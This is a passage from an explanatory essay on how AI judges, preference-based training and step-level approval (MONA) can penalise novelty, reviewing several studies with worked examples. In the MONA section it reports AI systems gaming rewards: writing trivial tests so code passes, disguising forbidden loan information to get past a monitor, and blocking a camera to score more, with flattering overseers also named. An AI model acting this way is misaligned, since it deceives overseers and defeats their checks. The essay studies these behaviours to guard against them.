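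All of these labels come from AI models. Two of the three auditors were also among the models that proposed and carried out experiments, and the two models that checked for earlier work agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. The auditors did catch eight of the ten faults Kanke planted, and they raised no false alarms about the ten originals. Still, the study covers seven papers in one field, with one run per condition and no human judges for comparison. It is a single-author preprint that other researchers have yet to check.

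### Training on judgements of ideas

A judge's preferences matter more once developers train models on them. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to judge ideas and then another to propose ideas that the judge ranked highly. The judge read the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period and predicted which had more citations. Training on 720,341 such pairs raised the accuracy of the judge's larger version from 69.7% to 82.7%.

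The proposing model then read a paper and wrote a group of $G$ follow-up ideas. The judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(o_i, o_j),$$

where $s(o_i, o_j)$ is 1 if idea $i$ beats idea $j$ and 0 if it loses.

This reward depends on how consistently the judge prefers one kind of idea, not how strongly. Given two conventional and two novel ideas of equal quality, a fair judge would give each an average reward of 0.5. If the judge picks the conventional idea in 60% of the mixed comparisons, the conventional ideas average 0.57 and the novel ones 0.43. If it always picks the conventional idea, however slight its preference, the averages are 0.83 and 0.17. A grant panel that took a tenth of a point off every novel proposal would change few decisions, but a preference that small and consistent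 could dominate this kind of training.

How a judge that learns from citations treats novelty probably depends on how long the papers have had to collect them. In the study by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, highly novel papers were cited more than others only after a few years. A judge trained on recent papers might therefore learn to mark novel ideas down, while one trained on older papers might learn to favour them. Tong and colleagues used papers published up to the end of 2024, so their data include both recent and older papers.

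Judges reportedly preferred the trained model's ideas to those of the same model before training. This shows that the training worked as intended. However, AI ideas also scored higher than experts' ideas in the first study by Si and colleagues, and that lead disappeared once people tried the ideas out.

Developers could train on the results of experiments instead, as Si and colleagues propose. Kanke mentions two projects that already carry out every candidate idea, one to train a model that scores hypotheses and one to learn from large batches of executed ideas. Rewarding results keeps the judge's taste in ideas out of training, but only for ideas that are cheap and quick to test. Developers could still end up favouring modest ideas, because their results arrive in time to be used for training.

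Nobody has yet measured how strongly this kind of feedback affects research as a whole. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) models AI-assisted research and peer review as influencing each other. One coefficient in the model represents how the method of review changes the rewards of different research strategies. Estimating it would require data on both the strategies researchers choose and the results they get, but existing studies usually record only one of these.

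## Human preference ratings that favour familiar text

Tong and colleagues trained a model on judgements of research ideas, but most language models learn from people's comparisons of ordinary answers, such as two summaries of the same post. If people slightly prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers, training can make the model give familiar answers far more often.

### Learning from comparisons

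Developers start with a base model, which has learned to predict the next word across a vast collection of text, and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, describe the usual next steps, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same request, and a separate reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting version, because a model optimised too hard for the score can exploit the reward model's mistakes. The weight of this penalty, $\beta$, was 0.05 in Kirk and colleagues' experiments. Direct preference optimisation (DPO),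 a popular alternative, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

The scores have a definite meaning. Under the standard (Bradley–Terry) model, if two answers have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, a person picks the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 0.35 gives about 59%.

### A preference for predictable text

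Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters have a typicality bias. They draw on psychologists' findings that people like what they have met before and find easily read statements more believable. They measure an answer's familiarity by the average log-probability that a base model gives to its tokens (words or pieces of words). Common phrasing gets a higher average because it appears more often in the base model's training data.

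Familiarity is hard to separate from quality. Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which human raters scored each answer for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness scores, and tested whether the more familiar answer in each pair tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The weight on familiarity is $\alpha$, which would be zero if there were no bias. They then repeated the analysis with all 28,283 pairs, adjusting for differences in correctness.

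| Pairs | Base model used to measure familiarity | α (standard error) | Odds of winning when one standard deviation more familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally correct | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 (0.07) | 1.42 to 1 |
| Equally correct | GLM-4.5 | 0.65 (0.07) | 1.47 to 1 |
| All, adjusted | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 (0.05) | 1.80 to 1 |
| All, adjusted | GLM-4.5 | 0.49 (0.05) | 1.83 to 1 |

When two answers are equally correct and one is a standard deviation more familiar than the other, raters should therefore prefer the more familiar one 59% or 60% of the time. The odds that they prefer it are higher in the full set, although $\alpha$ is lower, because those pairs differ more in familiarity.

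One of two equally correct answers may still be clearer or more complete, and clear writing is probably more predictable too. Length could also matter, because text tends to become easier to predict as it goes on. Longer answers may therefore have higher average predictability, and raters may prefer them for their extra detail. The regression on equally correct pairs has familiarity as its only predictor, so $\alpha$ may partly reflect real differences in quality. If familiar phrasing makes an answer easier to use, a rater asked about helpfulness is right to give it some credit.

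Zhang and colleagues also checked 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets, using five base models to measure how familiar each answer was. The preferred answer was the more familiar one 54% to 62% of the time. The pairs were not matched on quality, so raters may have chosen the more familiar answers for their quality rather than their familiarity. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the four datasets, which suggests that AI judges may share the preference, whatever its cause.

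### How training amplifies the preference

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $i$, and $q_i$ its probability after training. If each answer has reward $R_i$, training tries to maximise

$$\sum_i q_i R_i - \beta \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the KL divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting one. The $q_i$ must add up to 1, so at the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can bring no gain. The derivative with respect to $q_i$ must therefore be the same for every answer:

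$$R_i - \beta\log\frac{q_i}{p_i} - \beta = \text{constant}.$$

Solving for $q_i$ gives

$$q_i \propto p_i\, e^{R_i/\beta}.$$

Now suppose that the learned reward has two parts, the answer's real quality $r_i$ and a bonus for familiarity, so that $R_i = r_i + \alpha \log p_i$. Since $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log p_i} = p_i^{\alpha/\beta}$, the trained probabilities become

$$q_i \propto p_i^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_i/\beta}.$$

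Two equally good answers might start with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Their quality terms cancel, so if $\alpha/\beta = 2$, training cubes their probabilities to 0.512 and 0.008, which normalise to about 98.5% and 1.5%. Training has raised the odds in favour of the first answer from 4:1 to 64:1, although it is no better than the second.

| α/β | Familiar answer's share | Other answer's share |
|---|---|---|
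| 0 (no bias) | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| 1 | 94.1% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

The same bias has a larger effect when the pull towards the starting model is weaker, because halving $\beta$ doubles $\alpha/\beta$. The rarer answer can still keep its 20% share, but only if its quality exceeds the familiar answer's by $\alpha\log 4$, or about $1.39\alpha$.

It is tempting to put Zhang and colleagues' estimate of $\alpha$ straight into the formula, but the two use different quantities. They estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, while the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the total. For an answer that is one token long, these are the same. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and Kirk and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.05, the exponent would be $1 + 0.57/0.05 = 12.4$, and the 20% answer would all but vanish. For answers of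 100 tokens, the average is a hundredth of the total, so the exponent falls to

$$1 + \frac{0.57}{100 \times 0.05} \approx 1.11,$$

and the 20% answer keeps a share of 17.6%. Long answers usually differ in probability by much more than 4 to 1, so even this exponent can matter. But the example with $\alpha/\beta = 2$ illustrates how the mechanism works and is not an estimate of its size in a real system.

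The formula also assumes that preference training starts from the base model, but it usually starts from a version that developers have fine-tuned on examples. That version may favour different text.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to change the request and leave the trained model as it is. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of one joke. They reason that a narrowed model answers a request for one joke with its most typical joke, but that its most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set.

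They tested this on poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 outputs per prompt. The new request produced outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in meaning as those from asking for one answer at a time. In one example, three ordinary requests for a story each produced one about a woman called Elara who had vanished and left her side of the bed cold. The new request produced stories about an email from a friend, the death of the last star and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

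People also rated how much the two outputs in a pair differed, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). These ratings help show which part of the request matters.

| | One answer at a time | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from just asking for five. For poems and stories, most of it came from also asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a less favourable result. In its test on simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers when asked plainly for up to 100, and 77.6% with Zhang and colleagues' original prompt. Most of that difference seems to come from the position of the instruction, because a plain request in the same position as theirs reached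 only 76.3%. Asking for probabilities therefore made little difference.

The remedy, asking for several answers, works to some extent, which shows that trained models can still produce unusual answers. It would probably help whatever made those answers rare, so its success is only weak evidence that raters' taste was the cause. The method also uses more computing per request, and smaller models sometimes write worse with it.

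### Variety lost during training

Kirk and colleagues made one of the first careful measurements of how preference training affects variety. They used versions of Llama, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, that could summarise Reddit posts or follow instructions. They generated 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs and measured how much the outputs differed in wording and meaning, and whether they contradicted one another. Models trained with RLHF gave much less varied outputs for the same input than models that had only learned from examples. On some measures, their outputs were also more alike across different inputs. RLHF also made the models better at handling unfamiliar kinds of input, which gave developers a reason to accept the loss of variety.

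*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tested the open model OLMo-2-7B at four stages: as a base model, after training on examples, after DPO and after training with outcome rewards. Variety fell at every step, as predicted in the study's registered plan.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three lines of the newer Olmo 3 that start from the same base model. They measured how much the outputs varied in meaning on 15 tasks, including summaries, code and stories. The table gives changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

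| Version | Training on examples | Training on comparisons | Outcome rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Both full lines of training, Think and Instruct, end with about a third of the original variety, but they lose the rest at different stages. The examples for Think came from only two other AI models, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's training on examples started with the already narrowed Think model, and the broader examples restored about 40% of the variety Think had lost. Think had already lost so much variety that training on comparisons could remove little more.

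Zhang and colleagues themselves found a similar sequence in Tulu 3, another open model family. Variety in poems fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after training on examples and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the loss came before the model had learned from any comparisons. This counts against the claim that raters' taste is the main cause, although the examples may carry some of that taste. Instruct's examples came partly from GPT-4 and similar models, which developers had trained on human preferences. Some of its comparisons also came from a GPT judge, so even the 23-point loss at the comparison stage doesn't measure the taste of human raters.

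Some loss of variety benefits users, because a model that stops giving wrong answers will vary less. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, 83% of the loss of variety remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% on a set of short programming problems. On stories, an AI judge preferred the fully trained models to the base model more than 97% of the time, while the number of effectively different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

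*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the variety in models' output with that of the text they are meant to match. It finds that some models' output varies too much rather than too little, depending on the model and the dataset. Training on examples could bring variety closer to the target, whether it started too high or too low.

### Other causes

Training can narrow a model's answers even if raters have no taste for the familiar. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, locate the cause in the training objective. Dividing the trained probability of one answer by that of another gives

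$$\frac{q_1}{q_2} = \frac{p_1}{p_2}\; e^{(R_1-R_2)/\beta}.$$

If two answers earn equal rewards, a 4 to 1 ratio between their probabilities stays the same however long training continues, so an answer that was rare at the start remains rare. When the pull is weak, even a slight difference in reward makes the better-rewarded answer far more likely. With $\beta = 0.001$, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

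That lead could come from anything the reward model responds to, including real quality. If the answer that began at 20% had the 0.01 lead, it would end with 99.98% of the probability. A model can therefore lose nearly all its variety by settling on its less familiar answer, so measuring lost variety alone doesn't show that training favours convention. A typicality bias would make training favour the familiar answer, because it gives that answer the lead whenever quality is equal.

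Researchers also disagree about whether the pull towards the starting model helps or hurts. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that variety keeps falling without the pull, and that the pull preserves some of the base model's variety but lowers training accuracy somewhat. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximising average reward. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to how common training methods measure the distance between the trained model and its target, which favours settling on one good solution over covering several. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a strong pull keeps answers in the starting model's proportions, so rare answers stay rare, while a weak pull lets small differences in reward determine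 which answers the model gives.

Training a model with rewards for correct results can also narrow the range of methods it uses, even though no rater's taste is involved. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a common pattern in which this training makes a model more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Suppose one method solves 60% of problems and a less common one solves the other 40%. A model that picks between them at random solves half of the problems at the first attempt and almost all of them within ten. A model that always uses the first method solves 60%, whether it makes one attempt or ten.

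The Olmo 3 results are mixed on this point. In Instruct, outcome rewards removed 37% of the base model's variety on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. But RL-Zero, which learned from outcome rewards alone, kept 93% of the base model's variety across all tasks. One reason may be that its training didn't affect some of those tasks. Its stories were about as varied as the base model's, and no better.

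Several training methods try to prevent the loss. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists one that keeps rare, high-quality answers when selecting training data, and another that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the starting model rarely gives, by just enough to make all good answers equally likely. In the 80–20 example, both answers would end at 50%. However, which answers count as good still depends on the reward, so a reward model that strongly favours familiar text could exclude an unusual answer before the correction applies, much as low scores can keep a novel proposal out of a partial lottery.

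### Familiar wording and conventional approaches

Zhang and colleagues measured how predictable an answer's wording is, not how conventional its approach is. A scientist can describe an unprecedented experiment in ordinary prose. The medical school's reviewers marked down proposals that combined topics in unusual ways, and nothing suggests that those proposals were oddly written.

A bias towards familiar text can even favour a novel approach, because the formula applies to exact texts and one approach can be worded in many ways. Suppose a starting model proposes a conventional approach 80% of the time, in eight equally good wordings with probabilities of 0.1 each, and a novel approach 20% of the time, always in the same words. With $\alpha/\beta = 2$, training cubes each probability. The conventional wordings then total $8 \times 0.1^3 = 0.008$, and the novel one has $0.2^3 = 0.008$, so after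 rescaling the novel approach has risen from 20% to 50%. Real models may well go the other way, since conventional approaches probably have the most standard phrasing too, but this is a guess.

The raters in these datasets also compared finished answers and summaries, whereas grant reviewers judge plans whose results nobody knows yet. To test whether raters would favour conventional plans, researchers could take two equally promising approaches, one conventional and one unconventional, write each in both familiar and unfamiliar language, and ask people to compare all four versions. Si and colleagues have already used a language model to put research proposals into a common style, so producing the four versions should be feasible. Judging that two untried approaches are equally promising would be much harder.

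The Olmo 3 models give some reason to think that training affects content as well as wording. Think's final model told more similar stories than the base model, but in more varied language. From the base model to the final one, the measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. On the grade-school mathematics problems, 16 solutions from a fully trained model amounted to only about 1.3 different ones. This is the closest these measurements come to counting different approaches, but such problems often have one obvious method. Karouzos and colleagues also removed Think's written reasoning before measuring, and that reasoning may have included other methods.

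## Training AI on approval of each step

Preference ratings usually apply to one finished answer. An AI agent that works on a task for hours takes many steps before there is a result to judge, so its developers must decide whether to train it on the result, ratings of its steps, or both. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which Farquhar and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, relies on ratings of steps. It never uses later results to revise the credit for an earlier step, so if overseers mark novel steps down, a later success won't correct the low ratings.

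### How MONA trains a step

In ordinary reinforcement learning, later rewards count towards the steps that led to them. If $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, training adjusts the system's behaviour at that step to increase

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots,$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Training therefore reinforces a step that earns nothing itself if large rewards tend to follow it.

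MONA replaces everything after the first term with an opinion. The system acts, and an overseer rates how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. Training then adjusts that step to increase

$$r^I_i + r^A_i,$$

where $r^I_i$ is any immediate reward, often zero in the middle of a task, and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's approval. The same thing happens at the next step. The training itself is short-sighted ("myopic"), and the foresight comes from the overseer.

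This removes the incentive for cheating that takes more than one step. Suppose a system writes tests for a computer program, then writes the program, and earns a reward equal to the share of tests the program passes. The overseer rates thorough tests 0.8 and feeble ones 0.6. The program will pass 70% of the thorough tests or all of the feeble ones. If the final result counts ten times as much as the rating, thorough tests earn 0.08 + 0.7 = 0.78 under ordinary training and feeble ones earn 0.06 + 1 = 1.06, so the system learns to write feeble tests. Under MONA, the tests earn only their ratings of 0.8 and 0.6, so the system learns to write thorough ones. The overseer doesn't have to spot the trick, as long as feeble tests don't look better than thorough ones.

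The system can still gain by making a single step look better than it is, for example by flattering the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they think one-step cheating is easier to detect and usually less dangerous than cheating that spans several steps.

### Experiments with tests, loans and boxes

For the coding task, the team trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on 649 short Python problems. The model wrote ten tests per problem, and a fixed copy of the same model rated the tests for validity and correctness. The two training methods used the same ratings and rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of the first step.

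After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model typically wrote one trivial test and repeated it ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA-trained model wrote a program that sorted the list. It received less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The rating model's preferences probably affected this result. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of the method's designers, said that the rating model seemed to favour comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thought this was probably the main reason MONA avoided trivial tests, but the team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. The researchers had also told the model being trained to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement.

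In a second experiment, on loan applications, the model learned under ordinary training, but not under MONA, to disguise forbidden information to get it past a monitor.

In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, a simple agent pushes boxes into a hole on a 4-by-4 grid. The designers want it to push in one box, after which a camera ends the task. But each box earns a point, so the agent can score more by first blocking the camera with a box. To rate each move, the team calculated how well a policy that never cheats would do from there. Blocking the camera doesn't help such a policy, so it earns no extra approval.

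*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from the data the team released. After ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did what the designers wanted 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. In a separate run, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always cheated, and training it with MONA removed the cheating.

The team also varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to look, from 1 to 50. The agent cheated again once it could look far enough ahead to benefit from a blocked camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but in a range of settings it still did so without cheating. Lindner told Filan that the errors did much less harm than he had expected. But the errors didn't systematically penalize unusual moves, so the experiment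 provides little evidence about the effects of a novelty penalty. Lindner thinks systematic bias could be a bigger problem than random noise.

### A discounted step

Suppose a conventional next step is worth 5 and a novel one 6, counting everything each would lead to. An accurate overseer would rate them 5 and 6, and training would favour the novel step. But if the overseer takes off 1.5 because the novel step is unfamiliar, it gets 4.5. Training then makes it rarer, until the system almost never tries it and nobody sees what would have followed. The system may take the novel step a few times early in training and do well, but under MONA that later success doesn't increase the reward for the step that made it possible.

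Let $V_n$ and $V_c$ be the true values of the novel and conventional steps, and $d$ the extra discount on the novel one. The conventional step gets the higher rating if $V_n - d < V_c$, or

$$d > V_n - V_c.$$

A better novel step is rated below a conventional one only if the discount is larger than the novel step's advantage. A discount of 1.5 therefore hides small improvements but not large ones, at least if the overseer can tell how large they are. A novel step worth 7 would still be rated higher, at 5.5. When the discount exceeds the advantage even slightly, continued training can turn the small difference in ratings into a strong habit of avoiding novel steps, much as it does with preference ratings.

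With outcome reward, a system that sometimes tries the novel path can learn that it gives better results on average, but this may take many attempts. Suppose the system takes the novel path one time in twenty, and results on both paths vary with a standard deviation of 4. The one-point difference in average results reaches twice its standard error only after about 67 novel attempts, or roughly 1,350 attempts in all. That many attempts would be easy for a programming exercise that takes seconds, but impractical for a research project that takes weeks. Outcome reward also can't help if the system never tries the novel path.

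Developers can also combine the two signals. If training adds the final result to the step's rating with weight $w$, the novel step wins in this example when

$$4.5 + 6w > 5 + 5w,$$

so a weight above 0.5 is enough. In general, the weight must exceed $d/(V_n - V_c) - 1$. Unfortunately, the same addition also brings back the incentive to cheat. A brilliant step that nobody understands and the opening move of a cheat can produce the same pattern, a low rating followed by a high final reward. The final reward can't distinguish them if it is itself open to cheating.

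Another compromise is to let each step's reward include results from the next few steps. This gives credit to a novel step whose benefits appear quickly, and it is safe if cheating takes longer to bring a reward. In versions of Camera Dropbox where the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, training could include results from further ahead without teaching the agent to cheat. But nobody would know in advance how many steps a cheat takes in a real task.

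Looking further ahead doesn't always improve the choice. In an example that Lindner described to Filan, one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other gives −1, 10 and −100. An AI trained to look one step ahead picks the better path by luck. An AI trained to look two steps ahead picks the worse one, because the first two rewards add up to −9 on the better path and 9 on the worse one.

### Undervaluing a step without disliking it

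An overseer can rate novel steps too low even without bias. Suppose each rating estimates how well the overseer would do if they took over after the step. A novel step is worth 6 if the right unfamiliar moves follow it, but an overseer who doesn't know those moves would get only 4. The overseer would then accurately rate the novel step 4, below a conventional step rated 5.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with perfect training and exact ratings of this kind, a MONA-trained system earns at least as much reward on average as the overseer would. The overseer's own choice is one of the options at each step, so the highest-rated option must be at least as good. A standard theorem extends this from one step to the whole task.

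The guarantee also survives a novelty penalty, provided that the penalty never falls on the overseer's own choice. Let $Q(a)$ be the value of taking step $a$ and then letting the overseer finish, $d(a)$ the discount for novelty, $a_0$ the overseer's own choice and $a^*$ the step with the highest rating after discounts. Since the discount is never negative and is zero for $a_0$,

$$Q(a^*) \ge Q(a^*) - d(a^*) \ge Q(a_0).$$

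Any unusual step that is chosen despite its lowered rating is therefore at least as good as what the overseer would have done. Under these idealised conditions, a novelty penalty makes the system miss some chances to surpass the overseer, but can't make it worse than the overseer. Real ratings contain other errors too, so the guarantee is only a rough guide.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's move 37, from its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, is the usual example of a good step that experts doubted. Farquhar and colleagues write that such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because the foresight behind move 37 surprised people.

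Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks the example is weaker than it sounds. Lee was away from the board when AlphaGo played the move, and when he came back he thought hard about it rather than dismissing it. Commentators called the move unusual but seemed to understand some of its purpose once they saw it. Filan expects a strong amateur would have rated it low, but thinks a top professional of the time might have rated it highly. Lindner added that a team of experts could debate a move like this before rating it, and he agreed that a system trained that way might plausibly learn it.

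According to Filan, some openings that Go programs discovered are better examples of the problem. Experts saw no sense in the first move, but many of these moves make sense about ten moves later, in a game that typically lasts around 200. An overseer who explored ten moves ahead before rating such a move could approve it without waiting for the end of the game.

We also can't estimate from one famous move how often overseers' doubts are mistaken. People remember move 37 because AlphaGo won, and Filan points out that today's stronger programs don't rate all of AlphaGo's strange moves as good. For a fair estimate, we would need a record of every move that experts marked down, including the bad ones. Go is also unusual in having a perfectly clear measure of success. In most work, a surprising step followed by a high score might mean that the step was brilliant or that the score was wrong.

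To reduce this guesswork, Filan proposed training a Go program with MONA, using ratings from a program about as strong as a good amateur, and measuring how far the trained program surpassed its overseer. Lindner liked the idea but did not expect Google DeepMind, where he works, to run it. Researchers could extend the experiment by counting the strong moves that the overseer marked down and checking whether the trained program ever learned them.

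### Explanations, forecasts and long study

An overseer can investigate a step before rating it. In a post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a system could invent a new strategy and explain to people why it would work. The overseer could also consult forecasters, run a prediction market (where people bet on what will happen) or spend thousands of hours studying a step's likely consequences. Through any of these, the overseer might learn that the novel step in the example is worth 6.

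Applicants to the medical school competition could also explain their ideas, however, and reviewers still seem to have marked down the most novel ones. A system that earns approval through explanations may also learn to be persuasive rather than right, and according to the paper, explanations can make one-step cheating more likely.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the ratings, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The middle column of this table adds what each would mean for a novel step.

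| How the overseer rates a step | When a novel step gets full credit | Cheating over several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how he or she would finish the task | When the overseer could exploit the step personally | Least likely |
| Predicts how useful the step will be to the AI system | When the overseer can see why it helps | Unlikely |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a market or research team | When the predictor expects it to pay | Possible if the predictor foresees a cheat's reward but doesn't report the cheat |
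| Finishes the task personally in a simulator | When it pays in the overseer's hands | Possible if the system nudges the overseer into completing a cheat |
| Lets the AI system finish in a simulator | When it pays in the simulation | Likely if the simulator is realistic |
| Waits for the real result | When it really pays | As likely as in ordinary training |

The lower rows depend less on the overseer understanding the step, which gives novel steps a better chance but also offers less protection. Filan and Lindner agreed that the dangerous case is an overseer who can predict that a step will bring a high reward but can't see that it will do so by improper means. Similarly, the cheating came back when Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval.

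Careful study is also too expensive to apply to every step of a training run. A developer could collect a limited number of careful ratings and train a separate model to imitate them. But if few of the rated steps are unusual, that model will have little data for predicting how careful evaluators would rate unusual steps.

In Camera Dropbox, Heath compared the original exact approval with noisy, deliberately flawed and learned versions. The learned version uses two simple models, one estimating the probability that a move will lead to the intended behaviour and the other the probability that it will lead to cheating. The approval is the first probability minus the second. In the best run with learned approval, the agent never cheated, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval.

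That gap is weak evidence about learned approval itself, because the best run used only 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original experiments. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to cheat. Most settings also had only one run, and the paper gives detailed results only for the best learned version, so it doesn't show how the different kinds of approval compare. Still, Heath raises the possibility that weak overseers may prevent cheating only by failing to encourage anything, which would include good novel steps.

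### How a step differs from a grant proposal

Evidence about grant reviewers may not carry over to overseers, because a funder usually decides on a whole project at once, while a step can be much smaller. Lindner gives the example of an agent that works for an hour, instead of a day, before someone judges whether its approach is good.

Small steps let an overseer approve a test of an idea without accepting the idea. Suppose a novel project has a 20% chance of being worth 30 and is otherwise worth nothing, so its average value is 6. A sceptical overseer puts the chance at 15%, values the project at 4.5 and prefers a conventional one worth 5. Now suppose the system proposes a pilot that costs 0.5 and reveals whether the idea works. If it doesn't, the system can still do the conventional project. Even by the sceptic's estimate, the pilot is worth

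$$0.15 \times 30 + 0.85 \times 5 - 0.5 = 8.25.$$

The overseer should approve the pilot, and can consider its result when rating the next step. MONA allows this because it bars the overseer only from using what happens after the step being rated. In the comments under the team's post, a team member even recommended showing overseers the immediate consequence of each action in computer tasks, mainly to prevent simple mistakes.

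A small pilot isn't always possible. If a path needs five unfamiliar steps before it produces any visible result, the overseer must approve all five. If each step independently had an 80% chance of approval, the system would complete the path only $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of the time.

A novelty penalty might not push systems all the way to the most conventional option either. The medical school's reviewers seem to have preferred a little novelty to none, so training on ratings like theirs would favour modest departures from existing work and discourage large ones. Overseers may also overrate ideas that look new, and training on their ratings could then teach a system to appear original. Reviewers of AI-written research ideas, for example, gave high scores to ideas that looked new but did worse once people tried them.

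Lindner is optimistic about training research assistants this way. He finds it much easier to judge a research proposal than to write one, and often recognises a good idea that he wouldn't have had himself. If he is right, a system could go well beyond its overseers while doing only things they approve of. But early scores predicted little in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, which suggests that recognising a good idea is harder than it feels.

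Lindner also hopes that people will correct their biases when someone points them out, and says this may be a crux. An overseer who rates thousands of steps has more chance to learn than a grant reviewer who never hears what became of a rejected project. Developers could occasionally carry out low-rated novel steps in separate trials and show overseers what happened. This would let outcomes influence later ratings, which MONA tries to avoid, but it might be reasonably safe if overseers raised their ratings only when they understood why a step had worked.

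### When a preference for legible steps is worth its cost

MONA protects against cheating partly because overseers distrust steps they can't explain. Lindner told Filan that steps that set up a cheat usually look strange for the task, so an overseer will tend to rate them lower even without knowing what they are for. Training overseers to welcome anything unusual would remove some of that protection.

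Whether the protection is worth its cost depends on how harmful the bad steps are. Suppose that, among steps whose purpose the overseer can't see, a share $p$ are better than the conventional step by 1 and the rest are worse by $L$. Approving them all pays only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If a bad step harms as much as a good one helps, more than half of the steps must be good for approving them all to be worthwhile on average. If a bad step does 20 times as much harm, more than 95% must be good. A low rating for an opaque step can therefore be fair rather than biased, particularly when a system can do serious damage and the overseer can't tell good steps from bad ones.

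But a novel step can still be easy to understand, like the proposal to test whether a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. MONA requires overseers to withhold extra credit from steps whose worth they can't see. It doesn't require them to mark down a clearly explained step because it combines unfamiliar topics or disagrees with accepted opinion, and doing so would add little safety. A step that looks routine can also be part of a cheat. Good instructions would have overseers judge whether they understand how a step helps, without treating unfamiliarity as a fault in itself.

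Overseers may find it hard to tell whether they are marking down a plan because it is unfamiliar or because they don't understand it, since unfamiliar plans take more effort to understand. Giving them more time or a better explanation might therefore both reduce the penalty for novelty and improve safety. If they relied only on a forecast of a step's reward, they would not need to understand the step, which would help novel steps but reduce safety.

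### Step ratings in practice

Rating each step, which developers call process supervision, predates MONA. Uesato and colleagues proposed it for mathematics in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), and Lightman and colleagues studied it further in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). In mathematics, a rater can often check whether a step follows from the previous ones, so an unusual but correct step can get full marks. Raters have more room to penalize novelty when they must guess whether a step is promising.

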